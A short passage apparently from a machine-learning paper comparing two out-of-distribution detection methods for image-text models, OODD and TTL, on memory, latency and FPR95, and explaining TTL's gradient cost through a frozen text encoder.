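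OODD can also work with a much smaller store. In *TTL*'s tests of detectors built on a model of images and text, OODD used 4 MB of extra memory and took 8.23 ms per image, with an FPR95 of 23.64%. TTL, which learns text prompts by gradient descent, reached 14.21% in the same setting even when it stopped learning after 1,280 images. The prompts are inputs to the text encoder, so each update must send gradients through that encoder, even though its weights are frozen. Stopping early limits this computation to the first part of the stream.
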